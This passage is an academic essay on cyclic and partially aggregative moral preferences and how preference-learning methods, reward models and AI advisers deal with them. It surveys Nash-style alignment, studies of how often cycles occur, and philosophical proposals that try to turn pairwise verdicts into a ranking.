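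Training can still cycle, like a program that keeps switching to whatever beats its current option. With many standard methods, only the average of the policies tried so far settles. Munos and colleagues made the final policy settle by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model, but the penalty also changes the solution. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that another method reaches an exact solution without the penalty if some solution gives every answer a positive probability. A menu of just A, B and C meets that condition.

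This solution wouldn't satisfy a defender of ARC, however. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a Nash policy has to randomize when no answer wins a majority against every other. If raters follow each of the three verdicts 90 percent of the time, the policy chooses each option a third of the time, like a maximal lottery that ignores the margins. Although the method represents all three verdicts correctly, it cures headaches and lets someone die in a third of such cases.

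### Do the gains come from handling cycles?

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarizing text, with another language model as the judge. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), one version won 59.8 percent of comparisons against a model trained by RLHF. This doesn't show that handling cyclic preferences caused the wins, because the method has two other advantages. Its preference model sees both answers together, and it trains the language model directly to win comparisons, which is what the test measured.

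Swamy and colleagues' experiments separate the two explanations better. In one of their simulated control tasks, they created a cycle by combining groups with different preferences. The reward-model method always settled on a single behaviour, while their method consistently found the mixed solution. But their method also needed less data than the reward-model method when a single score explained all the preferences, so cycles don't account for all of its advantage.

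Later work has extended the approach. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which are used mainly to generate images. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) uses a graph of pairwise preferences instead of a score for each answer.

In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of model by giving each answer a Bradley–Terry score and adding a term for each pair of answers. Together, the pairwise terms can favour B over A, C over B and A over C. The researchers compared their model with Bradley–Terry and with the General Preference Model, which uses only pairwise terms, on a benchmark where a model picks the best of four answers.

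| Accuracy (percent) | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model, best version | Combined model, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Built on Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

These gains are small, and picking the best of four answers doesn't test whether a model can reproduce a cycle. Removing one constraint from a larger version of the combined Llama model raised its accuracy by 0.58 points, so minor design choices matter almost as much as the new term. Huang and colleagues also found that the term meant for cycles may have captured some of the ordinary ranking.

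A direct test of cycles used artificial data in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. Accuracy rose from about 50 to 75 percent as the models learned to recognize the best answer, then towards 100 percent as they learned the cycle. The combined model learned faster and ended with higher accuracy than the General Preference Model, whose smallest version never learned the cycle.

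They built these data with a method from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), an earlier paper on the General Preference Model. The method creates cycles by changing the criterion from pair to pair, for example by judging one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. No rater had to hold the resulting preferences. ARC also changes its criterion from pair to pair, so the artificial data show that a model could learn verdicts with ARC's structure, but they don't show that people's real preferences have that structure.

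### How often are preferences cyclic?

If someone chose between each pair of options by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns of results are cyclic. Large language models' choices form cycles much less often. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. The rate of cycles fell as models got larger, to below 1 percent for the largest.

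Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. On questions from the website Quora, more capable models had lower rates of cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Some cycles came from a tendency to pick the first option, or the second, whatever it was, which makes the choice random if the order is random. Without the models that had the strongest tendencies of this kind, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions. For a set of professional tasks, it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

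Cycles were more common when models judged long answers to questions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. Newer models have since surpassed all three.

*A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) found cycles in most of the seven human datasets it examined, which covered food, jokes, films, an election and video games. In five datasets, more than half of the items or players belonged to at least one cycle. These data combine many people's choices or many matches, so they don't show how often one person's preferences are cyclic.

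A person or model that follows ARC could also show a low rate of cycles in random triples. The rule produces a cycle only if the claims are the right distance apart and the groups are the right size, and most random triples won't meet both conditions. None of these studies reports how often people or models give cyclic answers about rescues like A, B and C.

### Are the cycles just noise?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether random variation around a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies. If it could, a model that usually picks X over Y and Y over Z should pick X over Z at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Seven language models broke this condition by more than chance would explain in nearly every test, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.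 But a model can break it without forming a cycle, for example by choosing X over Y 90 percent of the time and X over Z only 60 percent.

In one example, the model GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed a cycle when it had to decide whom a runaway car should kill. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model may switch between several rankings, each of them transitive. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ranking. It also divided people's answers to the car dilemmas into three groups. The largest (59 percent of the comparisons) tended to protect children and pregnant women, while another (26 percent) tended to protect doctors and executives. The researchers acknowledge that related errors across comparisons could look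 like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the language models.

A stable pattern isn't necessarily justified either. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 14B was asked which of two American cities has more people. Some of the rankings inferred from its answers put Denver third, and another put it 41st. Since populations are numbers, any cycle in these answers must contain a mistake.

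### Checking an AI adviser's recommendations

*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an AI adviser as a choice function that recommends one option from every menu. The adviser has an ordinary ranking of options but may misread the menu. Asked for an interesting economics paper, it might recommend one from a political science journal. The only restriction is that when one menu contains another, the options the adviser perceives in the larger menu must include all those it perceives in the smaller one.

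Suppose the adviser recommends X from a small menu and Y after somebody adds more options. It must still have been considering X when it recommended Y, so it must rank Y above X. Kops and Tsakas prove that a ranking combined with this kind of misreading can explain the recommendations if and only if the preferences inferred this way never form a cycle.

ARC's pairwise verdicts fail this test. If A is the only option, the adviser recommends it, and adding B changes the recommendation to B. Likewise, adding C to B changes it to C, and adding A to C changes it to A. The inferred preferences form a cycle, so no such misreading can explain them. An auditor who relied on this test would judge the adviser inconsistent even if it had applied ARC perfectly.

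Passing the test doesn't show that the adviser shares the user's values, because several rankings may fit the same recommendations. Under Kops and Tsakas's stricter test, an adviser that recommends X when Y is available must never recommend Y when X is available. An adviser passes it only if its recommendations match an ordinary ranking of the options on the menu. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test any AI system.

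### A planner that compares plans in pairs

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) describe a planner that may be the closest thing to a pairwise-claims rule in a working program. Like other critics of full aggregation, they object that adding up utilities implies that enough injuries are as bad as a death.

Their program uses several moral theories to evaluate each plan in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome of one plan "attacks" an outcome of another if some theory ranks the first outcome higher and the first plan also had the better expected result under that theory. A higher-priority theory can block an attack. For each plan, the program multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of attacks on it, adds up the results, and chooses a plan with the lowest total.

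In the test case, Hal has lost his insulin and can take some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. When Hal's and Carla's welfare had equal priority, the program chose to take the insulin, with a total of 0.109. Adding a theory that forbids stealing raised the total to 0.237 but didn't change the choice.

The planner compares plans in pairs but still ends up giving each plan a single number. As with Mann's rule, that number depends on the alternatives, so adding a plan that the planner won't choose can change which one it chooses. The planner doesn't implement ARC, because it requires each moral consideration to have a transitive preference relation and has no relevance threshold. Kolker and colleagues also exclude random choices, arguing that randomness may be unacceptable in ethical decisions. This rules out a Nash policy for A, B and C.

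### When should training remove a cycle?

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes how the developers check training data for cycles and near-ties. They correct comparisons that contradict a reward model based on trusted human judgments, or give them less weight. With this and other checks, their labels agreed with human judgments 93 percent of the time on objective questions and 84 percent on subjective ones, compared with 81 and 76 percent for human labelling alone.

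This makes sense if a cycle comes from carelessness, since a careful rater would want to correct the mistake. If the cycle comes from combining the preferences of people who disagree, no individual has made a mistake, and removing the cycle means deciding whose preferences should count for less. If a rater holds ARC's three pairwise verdicts on reflection, changing any of them replaces her moral view with a different one.

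Developers could try to tell these cases apart by asking the same people about A, B and C several times and varying the number of headaches. Careless errors should change from one attempt to the next and be most common when the options are nearly tied. A cycle that comes from combining different people's answers should disappear when developers look at each person's answers separately. Someone who follows ARC with the strengths used here should switch from B to C once there are more than 10,000 headaches, but choose A over C however many there are.

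Voorhoeve's survey doesn't show how common that pattern is, because it included no question about whether enough headaches could take priority over a serious harm short of death.

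## Can the rule be changed so that it yields a ranking?

Any ranking of A (save one life), B (spare 100 people a serious injury) and C (spare a million people a headache) contradicts at least one of the three pairwise verdicts. Philosophers have proposed several ways to give one up, and each also changes the verdicts in other cases.

### A fixed line between serious and minor claims

Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, trace the problem to the comparative test of relevance, which asks whether a claim is close enough in strength to the claim it competes with. They replace this test with a fixed line, and which side a claim falls on depends only on the claim itself. Their preferred rule has three parts:

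1. Claims above the line all count against each other, and you must satisfy the largest total of them.
2. Claims below the line never count against claims above it.
3. If only claims below the line are at stake, you may satisfy any of them but don't have to.

They draw the line using Liao's theory of fundamental conditions. These are the goods, capacities and options that human beings need for the basic activities of a good life, such as close relationships, learning and play. Death, paralysis and the loss of a limb or even a finger threaten these conditions, so claims to avoid them are above the line. Claims to avoid liver spots, grazes and hangovers are below it. A headache from eating ice cream too fast is below the line, but one caused by a brain tumour is above it.

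If the headaches in C are of the harmless kind, the rule ranks the options B, A, C. With the strengths used so far (100 for a death, 10 for a serious injury and 0.1 for a headache), B scores 1,000, A scores 100 and C scores 0. The rule then no longer implies that enough headaches outweigh 100 serious injuries.

Liao and Lim argue that their rule satisfies three conditions that the comparative test violates. The first is transitivity, which holds in a choice like A, B and C because the headaches count for nothing against either rival. The second is contraction consistency. If you ought to save a thousand people's legs when you could instead save one life or cure a vast number of liver spots, you still ought to save the legs when saving the life becomes impossible, because the liver spots don't count in either choice. The third is separability, which requires that if you are indifferent between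 one part of each option, your choice depends only on the other parts. Adding a hundred people with liver spots to both sides of a choice between one life and ten people's legs therefore doesn't change what you ought to do.

They argue from examples, but their point holds generally if each claim has a fixed strength. Each option then has a single score, the total strength of its claims above the line, which an optimizer can maximize.

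The rule also changes verdicts that many defenders of partial aggregation would want to keep. Voorhoeve assumes that no number of lost fingers outweighs a death, but here lost fingers are above the line, so enough of them outweigh a death. The third part of the rule is very permissive. It wouldn't require you to cure a million people's liver spots even if you could do it by waving a wand, and an optimizer maximizing the score would be indifferent between curing them and doing nothing.

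A stricter version requires you to satisfy the larger total of minor claims when nothing serious is at stake. Liao and Lim think this version faces a dilemma. If you can cure either five people's liver spots or ten people's, you must cure the ten. Now suppose the first option also saves Al's life and the second also saves Beth's. If you must still choose the second, Al loses any chance of being saved because of a few liver spots, which seems disrespectful to him. If you may choose either, adding an equal claim to both sides has changed the verdict, which violates separability. An optimizer can still get a ranking by accepting the first result. It would rank options by their serious claims and use minor claims only to break ties.

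A single line can't fit every view about ties. Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, thinks that a sore throat shouldn't decide which of two people to save from death. He thinks a hundred people's claims to keep a hand should decide it, even if no number of lost hands could outweigh a death. Under Liao and Lim's preferred rule, claims that can break a tie between two lives can also outweigh a life if there are enough of them. Liao and Lim allow for more than one line, but each new line would separate another pair of nearly identical claims.

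### Nearly identical claims on either side

Suppose a one-inch cut is just above the line and a 0.9-inch cut is just below it. You would then have to spare one person the longer cut rather than spare any number of people the shorter one. Enough one-inch cuts would also outweigh a death.

Liao and Lim accept both results. They reply that if the one-inch cut is really above the line, it must threaten something basic, perhaps by damaging a muscle needed for moving about or by being deep enough to create a serious risk of infection. If the shorter cut poses no such threat, the two claims differ in kind, however similar the cuts look. They make the same reply about duration. A minute of paralysis is unlikely to stop anyone from pursuing basic activities, but hours of it can.

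They add that the line could be fuzzy. Cuts longer than 1.5 inches might be clearly above it and cuts shorter than 0.5 inches clearly below it, with the status of those in between indeterminate. They point out that comparative views also have vague thresholds.

The first reply is convincing where a small physical difference has a large effect, but less so where the effects also come in small degrees, as mobility and pain often do. Making the line fuzzy doesn't remove the difficulty, because wherever in the fuzzy range the line falls, it separates two claims that are almost the same. If we accept only the verdicts that hold wherever in the range we draw the line, they are transitive, so the cycle doesn't return, but some pairs of options are left unranked.

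### A hundred small steps

So far, each claim has had one fixed strength. Suppose instead that we measure a claim by how much the person's welfare differs between two options, and put the line at 50. One person starts at level 100, and 100 million others start at 60. In each of 100 steps, she loses 1 and a different million of the others gain 0.5 each.

No claim in any single step is above the line, so the strict version requires every step, by 500,000 to 1. But the whole change takes her from 100 to 0 and gives each of the others only half a point, so her claim is far above the line and theirs are far below it. The rule therefore forbids the whole change, and the first outcome beats the last even though each outcome beats the one before it.

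The permissive version allows each step but doesn't require it, so its strict verdicts don't form a cycle. One outcome beats another only if she is at least 50 points better off in it. But its ties aren't transitive, so it still doesn't give a ranking. An agent could take 100 permitted steps and reach an outcome that it could not permissibly have chosen over the one it started with.

Liao and Lim's own definition avoids this problem because it classifies a claim by whether the person would lose a fundamental condition, however small the change in her welfare. Suppose she can move about unaided at level 50 but not at 49. The fifty-first step then takes a fundamental condition from her, so her claim against it is above the line and the rule forbids the step, even though she loses only 1 point.

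To get a ranking in every case, they would also have to weigh serious claims by the condition at stake and not by the change in welfare. Otherwise cycles can still occur. Suppose people have a fundamental condition if and only if they are at level 50 or above:

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Each of a million others |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 49 | 60 |
| Second | 50 | 49 | 60.5 |
| Third | 49 | 51 | 60.5 |

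Under the strict version, the second outcome beats the first, because nobody crosses the line and the small gains add up to 500,000 against Ann's loss of 50. The third beats the second, because Ben's gain of 2 and Ann's loss of 1 both cross the line. The first beats the third, because Ann's loss is now 51. If each condition instead has a fixed weight, an option's score is the total weight of the conditions it secures for people, so no cycle is possible.

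A threshold on welfare levels would also yield a ranking if the rule scored each outcome by those levels. For example, the rule could first minimize people's total shortfall below 50, then maximize total welfare among the outcomes that tie. In the hundred-step case, this rule would approve the first 50 steps and reject the rest. But it would also let a million people fall from 100 to 50 if that raised one person from 49 to 50.

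Liao and Lim distinguish their view from theories of this kind, such as sufficientarianism, which holds that it is especially important for everyone to have enough. Liao and Lim address what people are owed and take no position on which outcomes are better.

### Counting each extra person for less

Brown considers another repair, Weighted Numbers, in which each extra person counts for less than the one before. If the weights shrink fast enough, a group's total can't exceed a fixed limit, however large the group is.

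For example, suppose each further person counts 0.2 percent less than the last. If n people each have a claim of strength s, their total is

s × (1 + 0.998 + 0.998² + … + 0.998ⁿ⁻¹) = 500s × (1 − 0.998ⁿ).

However large n is, this is less than 500s. Headaches can never add up to more than 50, so no number of them outweighs a death. But 112 headaches still outweigh one serious injury, and 11 serious injuries still outweigh one death. These look like the verdicts a defender of partial aggregation wants. In the running example, the totals are 100 for A, about 907 for B and just under 50 for C, so the ranking is B, A, C. However, a million headaches no longer outweigh 100 serious injuries, and even a billion wouldn't.

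Brown objects that the ceiling also applies when the competing claims are nearly equal, so preventing enough ten-minute headaches would be better than preventing any number of nine-minute ones. Suppose a headache's strength is proportional to its length, with strength 10 for ten minutes and 9 for nine. With the weights above, the ceilings are 5,000 and 4,500. The total for ten-minute headaches passes 4,500 at 1,151 headaches, so preventing that many would be better than preventing a billion nine-minute ones.

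This contradicts the idea behind partial aggregation, since the two kinds of claim are almost equally strong. Making the weights change more slowly doesn't help, because without a ceiling, enough headaches would again outweigh a death. So the rule draws a sharp line between similar claims, as Liao and Lim's does, but only in large groups.

Weighted Numbers can also produce cycles if we measure claims by the difference between two options. In the case of Ann, Ben and Cleo, each move gives two people ½ and takes 1 from the third. If the second person's gain counts even slightly less than the first's, the two gains add up to less than 1. The single loss then outweighs them in every comparison, so the three outcomes form a cycle again.

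### Ranking outcomes and constraining actions

In *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, Rüger (2020) leaves the ranking of outcomes fully aggregative and limits when you should act on it. If one person has much more at stake than anyone whose interests conflict with hers, you ought to do what serves her. Otherwise, you ought to bring about the best outcome.

An optimizer could use the ranking of outcomes, which puts C first, B second and A third. But the verdicts about action are still cyclic. The dying person can veto C when the alternative is A, because a claim to be spared a headache is so much weaker than a claim to be saved from death. She can't veto B, and the injured people can't veto C. So you ought to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. Rüger accepts that "ought to be chosen over" is not always transitive.

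The rule also goes wrong when all three options are available. The injured people's claims are close enough in strength to the dying person's to remove her veto, so the rule selects curing the headaches, which is the best outcome. Rüger notices a similar problem when the options are to save Ann's life and Bob's finger, to save Carl's life, or to save the fingers of many other people. Carl's claim conflicts with Ann's and is equally strong, so neither has a veto, and the rule selects saving the many fingers.

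The proposed remedy first removes any option that contains no claim close enough to the strongest one. This eliminates C and leads to B, as under Voorhoeve's global test. But if A becomes unavailable, C is no longer eliminated and wins, so the rule violates contraction consistency.

The rule also has a problem when there are only two options. Suppose you can save one life or cure a million headaches. You should save the life. Now suppose ten people facing serious injury join the dying person's side and one joins the other. That one person's claim removes the veto, and the headaches' side wins by 100,010 to 200, even though more people joined the dying person's side. Liao and Lim use a case of this form to argue that Rüger's rule violates separability. Rüger thinks such results seem odd at first but are defensible, because once someone on the other side has a comparable claim, the dying person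 no longer has far more at stake than each of her competitors.

### Which forms of partial aggregation are still defensible?

Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, argues that we should reject every version that has this last kind of result, because adding equally strong claims should never make the side that gains more of them less worthy of choice. Rüger's rule violates this principle.

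But Hart is willing to give up another principle, Weak Additivity. It holds that if one group ought to be saved over a second, and a third over a fourth, then the first and third together ought to be saved over the second and fourth together. Hart shows that partial aggregation can't satisfy it by comparing four groups: one person facing death, 100 facing paraplegia, five facing the loss of a limb and 1,000 facing the loss of a finger. Suppose lost fingers are relevant to paraplegia but not to death, and the numbers are large enough to give these verdicts:

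- The limbs beat the death.
- The fingers beat the paraplegia.
- The death beats the fingers.
- The paraplegia beats the limbs.

A further case puts the death and the paraplegia on one side and the limbs and the fingers on the other. The first two verdicts imply that the limbs and fingers should win, but the last two imply that the death and paraplegia should. Any choice between the two sides therefore violates Weak Additivity.

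Hart thinks this is acceptable because claims interact, just as a football team with better players in every position can lose to one that plays well together. The proposed alternative, Match by Closeness, compares each claim with the relevant claim on the other side that is closest to it in strength. In the combined case, it matches the lost limbs with the paraplegia, which leaves the death unmatched, so the side with the death wins.

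This may be a good defence of partial aggregation, but it doesn't provide a ranking. Hart's four verdicts already form a cycle in which the limbs beat the death, the death beats the fingers, the fingers beat the paraplegia and the paraplegia beats the limbs. Match by Closeness also doesn't change the verdicts on A, B and C, because each group contains only one kind of claim and so the claims can be matched in only one way.

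Hart's argument assumes that relevance is relative, so it doesn't apply when the line for relevance is fixed. Liao and Lim would reject the verdict that the death beats the fingers, since lost fingers are above their line. The groups then have an ordinary ranking, with the fingers first, followed by the paraplegia, the limbs and the death.

### The two extremes

Full aggregation ranks the options C, B, A, so it gives up only the verdict that you should save the life rather than cure the headaches.

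Hart illustrates the drawback with a case from Scanlon. Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, where his hand has been crushed and he is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. If there are enough viewers, full aggregation requires leaving him there until the match ends.

Adding is hard to avoid for a formal reason. The notes to Rüger's *Aggregation with Constraints* (2020), the journal version of the proposal, cite a theorem by Broome that a ranking of outcomes is separable if and only if it is fully aggregative. Rüger points out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to partial aggregation, whose verdicts aren't transitive. But the theorem matters once a repair has made them transitive. Liao and Lim's preferred rule satisfies separability because it is also a sum, with every minor claim valued at zero.

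The theorem doesn't apply to leximin, because it assumes that a small enough change in people's welfare never reverses a strict verdict, and under leximin it can. Leximin is separable but not additive, because it gives the worst-off person absolute priority. It ranks the options in the order A, B, C, which keeps the verdict for the life over the headaches but gives up the other two. It also ranks raising one person from level 1 to 1.01 above raising a million people from 2 to 100.

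In the hundred-step case, rules based on welfare levels all choose an outcome, but not the same one:

| Rule | Level at which the one person ends up |
|---|---|
| Full aggregation | 0 |
| Welfare threshold at 50 | 50 |
| Leximin | 60 |

Full aggregation approves every step, since each adds 499,999 to total welfare. Leximin stops when she is at 60, because the next step would make her worse off than everybody else. If the others had started at 10, she would have fallen to 10. The welfare threshold rule stops at 50, the level we chose for the threshold, as long as the others start at 50 or above. If they had started at 10, their gains would have reduced the total shortfall at every step, and she would have fallen to 0. No ranking can approve all 100 steps and still forbid the change they add up to, so anyone who wants a ranking has to accept either that at some point a loss of 1 matters more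 than a gain of half a point for each of a million people, or that she may lose everything.
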